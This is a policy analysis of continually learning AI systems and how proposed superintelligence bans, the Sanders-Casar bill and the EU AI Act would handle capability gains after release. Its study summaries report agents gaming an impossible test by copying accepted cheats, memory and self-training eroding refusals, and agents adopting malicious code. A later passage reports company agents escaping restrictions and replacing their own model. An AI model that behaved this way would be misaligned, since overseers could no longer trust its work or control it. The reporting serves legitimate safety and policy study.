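Memory can also change how an agent treats ordinary customers. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer service agent for 100 rounds, during which it stored its actions and the ratings they received. They tested it on ten queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 50 but had collapsed by round 60, which a forecast based on the first 50 rounds would have missed. The researchers found in the logs that, between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and begun to associate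 refunds with high ratings.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) reports a related test of 11 newer models. It used 40 cases, ten each from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the model a list of past actions and their ratings, then a new request. In customer service, ten of the models responded unsafely in 90% to 100% of cases with the list, while none exceeded 10% without it. GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe responses rose from 0% to 100% in customer service but stayed at 0% in finance.

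The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gave no unsafe response in any of the 40 cases. But it became less safe in all three tests by Zhao and colleagues, so its resistance to tempting ratings did not extend to harmful requests. The 40 cases were also designed so that the wrong action had been rewarded before. The results therefore show how easily models are misled by such a pattern, but not how often it would arise in a real shop or clinic.

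Reminding models to treat memories with caution had uneven effects. The reminder lowered GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe responses from 100% to 0% in sales but left it at 100% in customer service. Two other models did worse in sales with the reminder than without it.

### Unsafe tools, self-training and a counterexample

Agents that write their own tools can carry a mistake from one task to the next. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. For example, an agent first writes a tool for unpacking archive files and later uses it on an archive that might overwrite system files. Across eight models, the second task ended unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, and in 76% for the worst model, GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues found rates between 24% and 56% with newer models.

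Both groups also offered agents 371 software projects containing malicious code they had inserted. The best model tested by Shao and colleagues refused only 7.3% of them. Liu and colleagues report that agents adopted 82% to 95% of the projects, compared with none before they could learn in this way. That comparison exaggerates the effect of learning, because an agent that doesn't store or download tools cannot fail either test. The models were probably just as bad at avoiding unsafe code before, but they had no way to keep it for later use.

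When warned to treat downloaded code as potentially unsafe, Gemini 3 Pro adopted 2.7% of it, down from 95%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 adopted 3.1%, down from 86%. ByteDance's Doubao Seed 1.8 still adopted 83%. The large drops suggest that Gemini and Claude could detect the problem but did not look for it without the warning. However, every project in the test was malicious, so a model that refused everything would also have scored well.

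Evidence about the effects of changing a model's weights comes from models that train on problems they set themselves, which is similar to learning in use but not the same. Shao and colleagues measured the safety of two models with 7 billion weights every ten steps during 200 steps of this training, and found that it gradually declined. A self-trained agent for operating computers stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing websites. Further safety training raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

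Learning doesn't always weaken safeguards. Liu and colleagues let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where they could rewrite the file that sets their standing instructions. The researchers then gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and tried 30 attacks that hid instructions in web pages. The attacks succeeded less often on all four models. The success rate fell from 53% to 33% for Qwen3-32B and from 23% to 13% for DeepSeek-V3.2, but the other two models differed by only one attack each. About a third of the most popular posts on Moltbook discussed safety, and the agents seem to have absorbed some of that. One instance of a product could therefore become safer while another becomes less safe, depending on what each has read.

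### Cheating learned from teammates

Agents that work in teams also learn from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, mostly copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one test that expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The agents had instructions to report an impossible task and not to write code that merely satisfied the test.

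When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions, which an automatic check labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a cheat labelled as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The record gave agents both a working method and a sign that cheating was allowed. The method would add to their capability, while the permission would change their propensity to cheat. Vaid has evidence for both, but more for permission. Among single agents that saw no cheat but read that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that had an empty record without that sentence. When the record included a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, although the code shown was identical. The remaining 68% suggests that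 seeing a method also matters. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected almost every cheat, 59 of 172 agents that saw one still cheated.

The habit of cheating carried over to new tasks, but only within a session. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record. In the same conversation, 70% of those who had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose first record was also empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, a difference that could be due to chance.

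This is more encouraging about stored memory than the results on harmful requests, but it may depend on what the notes contain. Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat would do lasting damage if it entered a shared memory or training data. For example, ReasoningBank could store a cheat as good advice if the cheat fooled its judge.

Models also differ greatly. When Claude Opus 5.5 could see a cheat that had been accepted, it still reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. It identified the fault each time, so a lack of skill probably doesn't explain its honesty.

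### How much ability improves

Measuring gains in ability is harder than it sounds, because a strong model may score well on a series of tasks without learning anything from them. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, dealt with this by running each system twice on the same tasks, once with its accumulated experience and once starting fresh each time. If the average scores are *r*₁ with experience and *r*₀ without, and the highest possible score is *r*ₘₐₓ, the normalised gain is

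*g* = (*r*₁ − *r*₀) / (*r*ₘₐₓ − *r*₀).

A system that scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, out of a possible 1, has made up 0.15 of the 0.60 it was missing, a gain of 25%.

The benchmark covers six kinds of work, including software engineering, sales forecasting and poker. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names and earns more for using fewer exploratory queries. Halfway through, somebody reorganises the database, so part of what the agent has learned becomes false.

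The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history kept in context, gained 25.4%. The stronger Claude Opus 4.7, used the same way, gained 19.5%. Dedicated memory software did no better than keeping the history in context. With GPT-5.4, the popular memory product Mem0 matched plain context at about 20%, while ACE, a more expensive system, gained 8.6%. Agents often stuck with early mistakes despite feedback that they were wrong. These models date from the first half of 2026, and later ones may well learn better.

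Some memory methods make agents less capable. *PATH-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) compared DeepSeek-V4-Flash on its own with eight agents that ran on the same model and used stored memories or skill libraries. In runs where most of the earlier tasks were relevant, the model alone scored 70.2% on programming tasks. The best skill library, AutoSkill, raised this to 73.9%, while Agent Workflow Memory lowered it to 65.6%. Agent Workflow Memory also made all seven models less safe in the main experiment by Zhao and colleagues. The two studies' models and tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a memory method might make an agent both less capable and less safe.

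*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests agents on 120 professional jobs, each with five levels that build on earlier ones. The best of 17 combinations of model and agent software, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 42.2% of levels with one submission and 47.7% with feedback and a second attempt. The median improvement across all 17 was 5.3 percentage points, but feedback and a second attempt can raise scores even if agents retain nothing from earlier jobs. Isolating the effect of retention would require repeating the exam with memory wiped before each job. The researchers describe this test but did not run it.

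None of the three benchmarks tests systems that update their weights. One of the few figures for such systems comes from Fan and colleagues, whose self-edited model gained 6.6 points in mathematics, probably mostly because it finished more answers.

### Whether gains spread or level off

How quickly an agent stops improving depends on how much there is to learn. In the sales task in *Continual Learning Bench*, scores rose by the third problem and then held steady. In a task about radio signals, they climbed gradually as the agent built a map of the channels in use. In a medical task based on several linked studies, no system learned much, although experts had confirmed there was something to find. The longest of these tasks have tens of problems, so they can't show what a year of use would do.

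New experience can also undo earlier gains. Yang and colleagues had an agent repeat one task while working through others. The agent scored *p*₀ on its first attempt, with no experience, and *p*₁ after completing five tasks chosen because they help with the repeated one. It then worked through 100 more tasks, retrying the repeated one every 6 to 12 tasks.

Let *p̄* be its average score on those later attempts. The benchmark reports forward transfer, which is *p̄* − *p*₀. It also reports the average amount by which later scores exceed *p*₁ (backward transfer) and the average amount by which they fall short of it (forgetting). Backward transfer minus forgetting equals *p̄* − *p*₁, so the initial gain is

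*p*₁ − *p*₀ = forward transfer − backward transfer + forgetting.

In runs where 70% of the later tasks were ones that interfere, five well-chosen tasks raised the score of a simple agent that retrieves similar past programming tasks by about 20 points (5.06 − 3.13 + 18.06). The agent then lost 15 of those points as less helpful memories accumulated. More experience made it worse at something it had already learned, with no change to its weights.

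There is little evidence on whether learning in one field improves ability in another. AutoSkill, the best method for programming in *PATH-Bench*, scored slightly below the model alone on tasks that involved using tools. But each agent learned and took its tests in the same field, so this shows only that a method can suit some kinds of work better than others. Pacchiardi and colleagues list transfer between fields among the ways a learning system could surprise its evaluators. Their example comes from ordinary training, where adding program code to the data improved a model's reasoning in everyday language.

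### What the results mean for a capability limit

None of these studies tests whether a system can exceed a general capability limit by learning in use. The safety experiments mostly measure how systems tend to behave, which a superintelligence ban does not limit.

The ability benchmarks come closer, but Asawa and colleagues accept a task only if it requires learning something specific to that task that a model could not know from training. An agent that works out that a column called "vrf" marks verified purchases has learned a fact about one database. It already had the general skill of working out such facts at release. To test a general limit, researchers would have to give a system long experience in some fields and then compare it with a fresh copy across many others. Pacchiardi and colleagues list whether capabilities can grow indefinitely as an open question for evaluators.

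A regulator who measures ability through harmful tasks could mistake weakened safeguards for greater ability. The coding agent studied by Shao and colleagues went from producing harmful code for 0.6% of requests to 20.6% after only repairing ordinary software, with no change to its weights. On a hacking test that counted refusals as failures, this would look like a 34-fold improvement. Refusals stored in memory would cause the opposite error, because an agent that turns down harmless tasks appears less capable than it is. Testing a version of the model without refusals before and after learning would avoid the first error, but avoiding the second also requires removing the refusals from memory.

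The design of the software around a model can affect its performance more than feedback and a second attempt do. *Continual Learning Exam* tested each of six models in two agent programs, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. With one submission per level, the models' average pass rate was 9.6 percentage points higher in Hermes-Agent. Memory may explain part of that difference, but an approval that specified only the model would not account for any of it.

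Modest gains could still push a system over a limit if it started close enough. Suppose a regulator sets the limit at 65 out of 100 on a test that rewards learning from experience, and approves a system that scores 60 when it starts fresh. The largest gain that Asawa and colleagues measured would bring that system to about 70 after a few dozen tasks.

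## When a learning system breaks the ban, and who has broken it

If a system passes a capability limit by learning, the wording of the ban determines whether anyone has broken the law. A ban might forbid systems above the limit, systems that could easily pass it, or the work of getting a system past it. Legislators have proposed wording of each kind, and the best-known American bill mixes them.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

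Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Britain has a bill with the same aim.

The definition of superintelligence seems to have narrowed in those three weeks. The sponsors' first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), covers any system that equals or outperforms people at a wide variety of tasks, or "can easily be modified" to do so, and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the introduced text covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils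 bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) also describes a system that "exceeds" human ability. Neither report mentions systems that only match humans, or that could easily be modified to match or beat them.

The bill also covers systems that are not superintelligent but might lead to superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in a libertarian magazine, explains that the bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, and deployment inside a company counts. The first trait is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’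 ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists three more: a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

None of these five traits is learning after release itself, but modifying one's own functions comes close. The Qwen model that rewrote its weights for Fan and colleagues did this, at least to a copy of itself. Voyager probably has the trait too, because it writes programs and later calls them. An agent that only saves written advice is harder to classify, because its program and weights don't change. Cursor Tab changes several times a day but may lack the trait, because Cursor's training process makes the changes, not the model itself.

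The trait is also a capacity, which a system can have without using. The Qwen model was an ordinary frozen model until the researchers gave it tools for editing weights. Read literally, the bill could therefore ban a model whose owner never lets it change and allow one that its owner retrains every two hours on users' reactions.

The rest of the bill regulates systems below the level of superintelligence. Stan reports that it would pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has staff and clear rules. Companies would then need a charter, and would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment. Learning in use would add little to a system's count of operations. A self-editing session of the kind described earlier takes about 10¹⁹ operations, so a system trained with 9 × 10²⁴ would need 100,000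 such sessions to reach the threshold. More usefully for learning systems, the department would also monitor frontier AI "at all stages of the lifecycle", supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, according to the sponsors' first summary.

### Present ability, potential and conduct

The difference between the three kinds of ban is easier to see in the notation used earlier. Let *C*(*z*) be the capability of a system in state *z*, and let *L* be the capability limit. A ban on present ability makes a system illegal at time *t* if

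*C*(*z*ₜ) > *L*.

The main definition in the introduced Sanders-Casar bill works this way. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a model bill of 4 December 2026, seems to work this way too. It would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys certain systems, and would ban the most dangerous systems outright.

A ban on potential also counts the states that a system could reach. Let *R*ₖ(*z*) be all the states that somebody could bring about from *z* at a cost of at most *k*, in money, time and skill. The system is illegal if

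max { *C*(*z*′) : *z*′ in *R*ₖ(*z*) } > *L*.

The sponsors' summary uses the word "easily" in place of *k*. A year earlier, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would have officials determine "the potential for controlled AI systems to reach artificial superintelligence" (quoted in Reason, 2025). Their bill calls for an assessment and recommended measures, whereas the Sanders-Casar summary makes potential a ground for prohibition.

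A ban on conduct forbids an activity that might raise *C*, without measuring *C* itself. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is mainly a conduct ban, because it prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations whatever they produce. According to Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, Representative Ro Khanna of California plans a Human Control Over AI Act that would ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards exist. Casar has separately called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI.

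The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* falls between two of these. It would prohibit *development*, which is conduct, but people can tell whether a project was developing superintelligence only from what it made or was likely to make.

### Three systems that cross the limit

Three examples show how learning could take a system over the limit. In the first, CodeBot, the coding assistant that learns from all its users, crosses the limit in its sixth month. In the second, each customer has a separate instance, and one instance crosses the limit while millions of others do not. In the third, a system is over the limit only when it has a particular memory file, which anyone with access could delete.

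| | Ban on present ability | Ban on potential | Ban on conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBot crosses in month six | Illegal from month six | Illegal from release, if six months of use is an "easy" modification | Illegal from release if the rule covers learning in use, otherwise never |
| One instance crosses | That instance is illegal | Every copy may be illegal | Same answer for every copy |
| System crosses only with a memory file | Illegal while the file is attached | Every copy may be illegal once the file is easy to get | Legal unless the rule covers stored memory |

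A ban on present ability gives the most natural answers, but somebody has to establish when CodeBot crossed the limit. Suppose its score starts at 60 and rises by one point a month, so that it passes a limit of 65 at the end of month five. If the test is accurate to within two points, the regulator can place the crossing only between the end of month three and the end of month seven. A prosecutor would have trouble proving that the developer deployed an illegal system in month six. This window is wider for systems that learn more slowly.

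Under a ban on potential, the phrase "easily be modified" leaves unclear whether CodeBot's learning from ordinary use counts as modification. The change was easy in the sense that it happened by itself while people went about their work. But it took millions of interactions over half a year, and the word "modified" suggests that somebody set out to make the change. If ordinary use counts, CodeBot was illegal on the day the regulator approved it. If it doesn't, the ban on potential misses the kind of change that users are most likely to cause.

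Whether a ban on conduct covers a learning system depends on which conduct it prohibits. CodeBot learns from its users' reactions to do its own job better, but it doesn't design a successor, so a law against recursive self-improvement would probably not cover it, however capable it became. A law against "self-improving AI" might cover it from the first day, along with every agent that saves a useful note. According to Reason, the Sanders-Casar bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it.

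If only one instance crosses the ban's threshold, the consequences depend on how the law defines a "system". If a system is a product, one customer's copy could make the product illegal for everyone. Defining it as an instance lets the regulator shut down that copy and leave the rest running, which is surely the better result under a ban on present ability. But all the copies were identical at release, so the others could have reached the same state. How worried the regulator should be about them depends on how the customer used the copy that crossed. Wilf-Townsend imagines a model that slowly becomes better at helping to make a biological weapon through its use in a pharmaceutical company or a university laboratory. If a copy crossed by studying a laboratory's private records, the regulator would learn little about copies that draft letters. It would be alarming if a copy crossed by drafting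 letters, because many other copies doing similar work could cross too.

#### The file that makes other people's copies illegal

The system is above the limit with a memory file *m* attached, *C*(*θ*, *m*, *c*) > *L*, and the same weights are below the limit without it. A ban on present ability handles this case well if the law treats stored memory as part of the system. The copy is illegal while the file is attached, and the department could supervise the file's removal without destroying the model. Earlier use of the file would still be an offence.

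Under a ban on potential, an approved model can come under the ban without changing. If somebody publishes a memory file that lifts the model over the limit, every existing copy "can easily be modified" into an illegal system by downloading the file, though the copy's owner may never have heard of it. Such a file may take up only a few kilobytes. A small edit to the weights would have the same effect. GPT-6 Astra changed only 0.016% of the weights when it repaired the Qwen model's endless loops.

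The US National Firearms Act deals with a similar difficulty. It treats a weapon as a machine gun if someone can readily restore it to automatic fire. It also covers a set of parts from which someone could assemble a machine gun, but only if one person possesses or controls the parts. A ban on superintelligence could use the same condition, so that an offence requires having both the model and the file. This would spare people who have only the model, but they could still get a prohibited system by downloading the file, so publishing the file would need to be an offence too.

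### Does a ban on potential cover today's models?

The main objection to banning potential is that a capable general model could, with enough work, become many things. Reason makes a version of this objection to the precursor traits listed in Sanders and Casar's bill. When the two introduced the bill, they said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list, and either one is enough for the ban to apply. By the sponsors' own account, then, the bill would outlaw the AI that leading companies are developing now.

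The article supports this with an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was being used in research. As the article acknowledges, it is debatable whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill does not qualify "automate" with "greatly" or any similar word.

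A court interpreting the statute wouldn't be bound by a press release. It might hold that automating "the process" of AI research means automating all of it, and that today's models automate only parts. But a company that relied on this defence would risk prison for its managers.

The sponsors' first summary has the same problem even without the clause about modification. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, or AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. AGI usually means AI that roughly equals humans at most mental work. If Brockman was right, a ban on systems that "match" human performance would have covered a product already on sale. Sanders described something much narrower that day, a mind "smarter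 than any human" and able to operate beyond human control.

Supporters could answer that the bill is meant to cover today's models, especially if they believe that companies are already losing control of their systems. But Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. A ban on possessing a system would go much further than a pause on new work, because it would take away products that people already use.

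Resistbot's petition for the bill, *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, relays a different answer from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. He argues that laws often regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation, and that by the time anybody can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act. This is a good argument for drawing the line early, but it doesn't settle where experts should draw it. Learning systems strengthen the argument, because a system may already be over the limit when its test results arrive.

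The best reply is to give *k* a value. A statute could say, for instance, that a system is illegal if it could be brought over the limit either by a stated amount of ordinary use or by a skilled team with $100,000, one month and the methods available on the day of the test. Today's general models would then be legal unless somebody could show a path to the limit within that budget. This makes "can easily be modified" workable, but not "could lead to", which sets no bound on cost and no minimum probability.

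Under a fixed budget, an approved version could become illegal as tools improve, even if the system hasn't changed and its owner has done nothing. A change that needs a team of specialists this year may need only a better model next year. Approvals with an expiry date would at least tell owners when to check.

An overbroad definition also does more damage in a permanent law than in a temporary one, because systems wrongly caught by a pause come back when it ends. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long called for an AI agency and could accept a pause of several years, but he opposes the bill because he thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far (Marcus 2026, *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, written on the day of the announcement).

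### What somebody must have known

The first summary proposes up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, which usually means dissolving them. It compares the prison term with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Cappelletti writes that the maximum would apply "in some cases", and Reason reports that criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

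A company whose product learns from its users might not know what it is making, unlike people who develop a nuclear weapon. American criminal law usually defines recklessness as consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk, so the developer's fault depends on what it knew when it released the system and while it was running the system.

The results described earlier give a rough idea of what a developer ought to consider. Suppose that a system scoring *s* out of 100 could gain 25.4% of the points it lacks, the largest gain that Asawa and colleagues measured. It would pass a limit of 65 if

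*s* + 0.254(100 − *s*) > 65,

which is true for any *s* above about 53. A developer that releases a learning system at 60 without further thought is taking a risk that it could have worked out in a minute. At 40, the same gain would take the system only to about 55. But since no experiment has shown a system crossing a *general* limit through use, a developer today could honestly say that it knew of no such case. That excuse will last only until somebody publishes one.

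*Staples v. United States* (1994) suggests how American judges might treat an owner who didn't know that a system had broken the ban. Police found a rifle that could fire automatically, and its owner said that it had never done so for him and that he didn't know it could. The government did not dispute that wear and tear alone can turn some semi-automatic weapons into machine guns. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove the owner knew of the features that made the rifle illegal, partly because the offence carried up to ten years in prison. A learning system that drifts over a limit is much like a rifle that wears into a machine gun, and the sentence proposed for breaking the ban is twice as long. But the statute in *Staples* did not mention knowledge, and Congress can explicitly set a lower standard, such as recklessness.

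#### When control passes to users

Wilf-Townsend, who teaches law at Georgetown University, gives an example in which blame is hard to place. A developer takes effective precautions to stop its model from discriminating by race. A software company retrains the model for the insurance industry. An insurance agent then uses it for some time and unintentionally changes it until it discriminates illegally against clients.

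The agent caused the change but didn't intend it, and knows far less than the developer about how to prevent it. The software company could also be responsible, since it took a general tool into an industry with particular risks and rules. Wilf-Townsend argues that the companies that know most about models today also create their abilities and safeguards, which makes them the obvious ones to regulate. But when a model learns in use, control over what it becomes passes to people who cannot test it and may not know that it has changed.

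Wilf-Townsend sees the same weakness in "entity-based" regulation, which supervises a company's policies and practices instead of each model. If the important changes happen after release, good practice during development may not prevent them. This weakness has limits, because the developer still chooses the update mechanism *U* before release, including what the system may learn from and whether anybody can switch learning off. Wilf-Townsend also suggests that regulators may shift their focus to how developers let their models change.

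The insurance case also differs from a breach of the ban because discrimination has victims who may notice, compare their premiums and complain. A system that crosses a capability limit may just do its work better, so its user has no reason to object, and nobody outside notices until the new ability causes harm. Courts that wait for a complaint would therefore work less well for the ban than for insurance.

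Numbers separate the developer's knowledge from the user's even further. Suppose each instance has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the limit within a year, independently of the others. With a million instances, the chance that at least one crosses is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%,

and with five million it is above 99%. Each user can be almost certain that *this* copy is legal, while the developer can be almost certain that *some* copy is not. It would make little sense to call the users reckless. The developer is a better candidate, even though it can't say which instance will cross.

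Where the instance runs also matters. If a company hosts it, the company has the logs, the stored memory and the weights, and can stop it, but may not notice a problem. In July 2026, more than 1,000 of OpenAI's own agents found a way onto the internet and coordinated to break the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). If the instance runs on a user's own computer, nobody else can see it, and even the user may not notice if the agent replaces its own model unprompted, which Irregular found can happen.

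The bill's ban on possession makes this worse for users, because a person can possess a system without doing anything, whereas developing or deploying one requires action. If a user's instance acquires a precursor trait overnight, the user possesses a prohibited system the next morning and has broken the law, unless the offence requires knowledge or recklessness.

### Strict liability, testing and stopping

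Strict liability would make someone responsible when a system crosses the limit, whether or not they were at fault. If it applied to a company that designs the update mechanism and hosts the system, prosecutors and regulators wouldn't have to establish what managers believed, and the company would have a reason to stay well below the limit. It makes less sense for users, who can do little to avoid the penalty except stop using the product. Wilf-Townsend notes that extending liability to users and intermediaries would affect whether they adopt such systems at all.

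He also points out that some wrongdoers are hard to detect, or "judgment proof", meaning that they couldn't pay what they owe. A firm with assets of $1 billion that risks causing $100 billion of damage faces at most 1% of the loss. Threatening its managers with prison would add to the deterrent, but a 20-year sentence without any fault is hard to defend. *Staples* also shows that the Supreme Court is reluctant to assume that Congress wants such a sentence. Strict liability is therefore better suited to fines and orders against companies than to prison.

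It also gives a company that discovers a crossing a reason to hide it. In the memory file example, someone could delete the evidence in a second, and the system would pass its next test.

A duty to test avoids some of these problems because the offence is the failure to test, so a regulator can check the records without establishing the day on which CodeBot crossed the limit. The duty is also practical for CodeBot, since all its users share one set of weights. If there were a million separate instances, testing each one monthly at $100 per test would cost $1.2 billion a year. Testing a random 1,000 each month would cost $1.2 million a year and would reveal any drift that most copies share, but if only one instance had crossed the limit, each month's sample would have a 0.1% chance of including it. Testing every user's copy also means looking at what it has learned from that user, and Wilf-Townsend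 warns that continuous monitoring of individuals' systems could raise serious privacy concerns.

Under a duty to stop on discovery, anyone who learns that a system is over the limit must stop using it and report it. This is the least demanding rule for people who lack expertise, and nobody is punished for what they couldn't have known. But it rewards companies that avoid finding out. American courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but only if the person already believed that the fact was probably true, so a company that never considered whether its system was over the limit would escape liability. For companies, the duty to stop therefore works only if they also have a duty to test.

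"Stopping" also means different things in the three cases. CodeBot's developer could halt the updates and restore a checkpoint from before the crossing. The host of a single instance would have to suspend one customer's service and preserve the weights as evidence. Anyone who finds the memory file should detach it and give it to the regulator, because deleting it would keep the regulator from learning whether copies exist or how the system came to write it.

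Under these duties, a different person is responsible in each case. CodeBot's developer runs the updates and can test the result, so it should answer for a crossing in month six, but face criminal charges only if it knew of the risk and ignored it. If one hosted instance out of millions crosses, the host should answer for inadequate checks, and the user only if they knew. Whoever keeps or passes on the memory file after learning what it does is to blame. Responsibility is easiest to assign when a user deliberately pushes a system over the limit. Wilf-Townsend thinks there is a strong argument for holding such a user responsible, but he leaves open how far the developer should share the blame for building a tool that users could change in that way.

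The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February, would protect the developer of a frontier model from liability for "critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly. In return, the developer would have to publish a safety and security protocol and a transparency report. For a frozen model, this exchange at least makes sense, because the documents describe the system people use. But the developer of a learning system could publish accurate documents at release, never test the system again, and still claim the protection six months later, when the documents may no longer describe it. Making the protection conditional on recent tests of the running system would prevent this.

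## When a change requires new approval

A regulator can't repeat a full assessment every time a learning system changes, so the law needs a trigger, a rule that defines which changes are large enough to require a new test, report or approval. The superintelligence bans proposed so far are not in force, but several AI laws and bills already have triggers for other duties, and whoever drafts a ban will probably borrow from them. Most of these triggers suit a developer that chooses when to change its model.

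### Substantial modification in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, strictly regulates "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education and law enforcement. Before such a system goes on sale, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment to check that it meets requirements such as accuracy, documentation and human oversight. Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification" as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in that assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose for which it was assessed. A system modified in this way counts as a new one and needs a new assessment. Changes that result from the system's learning are exempt if the provider described and assessed them in advance.

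This trigger suits a learning system better than most triggers do, because it depends on the effect of a change, not on who made it. It also measures change from the original assessment, so small changes can add up and require new approval.

It can be hard to tell whether a change requires new approval. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a retailer that buys a high-risk system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer starts using it to choose employees for promotion, the purpose has clearly changed. But if the retailer only retrains the system on the last twelve months of applications, and its accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups, Schnurr treats the change as a grey area between routine maintenance and substantial modification. A version that learned from each recruiter's decisions could shift in the same way, but there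 would be no retraining date to prompt anyone to check.

A change to one AI system can also affect another. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate patients' surgical risk and a second to raise the alarm if they deteriorate after the operation. The second system uses the first one's estimates to set its alarm thresholds. An update that makes the risk estimates more accurate may therefore make the alarms less reliable, even though nobody has changed the alarm system. If both systems learned continually, each would keep changing the conditions under which the other passed its assessment.

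For a superintelligence ban, the main weakness of Article 3(23) is that greater capability does not by itself trigger a new assessment. A hiring system could become far more capable without any change in its purpose or compliance, as long as it still ranked applicants fairly, accurately and under human supervision. The article fits general-purpose assistants even less well because, as Schnurr notes, they usually have no initial conformity assessment to compare against. CodeBot, the hypothetical coding assistant, would probably not be high-risk. EU legislators have also agreed to postpone the high-risk rules until late 2027 or 2028.

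### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

Barez found no natural point at which CodeBot becomes a new version. The European Commission's guidelines, quoted in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), don't set one for changes that a provider makes to its own model. They treat everything the provider does to the model after the start of its main pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, so CodeBot would be the same model after a million interactions or ten million. However, the provider of a model with systemic risk has to assess that risk continuously.

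The guidelines apply a different test when another company modifies a model. That company becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. The Commission offers this threshold as a guide rather than a strict rule. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ operations. Recital 109 of the Act limits the new provider's duties to the modification.

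The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* has more detailed rules on reassessment. It is part of a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to meet their duties for models with systemic risk. A company that signs the code commits to a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market. It must repeat the assessment if it has reason to believe that something, such as a material change in the model's capabilities or propensities, has undermined its case that the risk is acceptable. If the company makes a "deliberate change", it must finish the new assessment before releasing that change. Otherwise it must finish within a "reasonable" time of learning of the problem.

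It is unclear which of these deadlines would apply to CodeBot. The developer deliberately switched learning on but did not choose what CodeBot would learn from any particular programmer. If every update counts as deliberate, each needs a full assessment before users receive it, which rules out continuous learning in practice. If only the decision to switch learning on counts as deliberate, the developer can wait until it notices a problem. The code limits this wait by requiring lighter tests throughout the model's life, at points the company defines by time, computation, access to tools or similar measures. In METR's example framework, a company runs such tests during development at every doubling of effective compute, after each phase of post-training and when the model shows new abilities on benchmarks.

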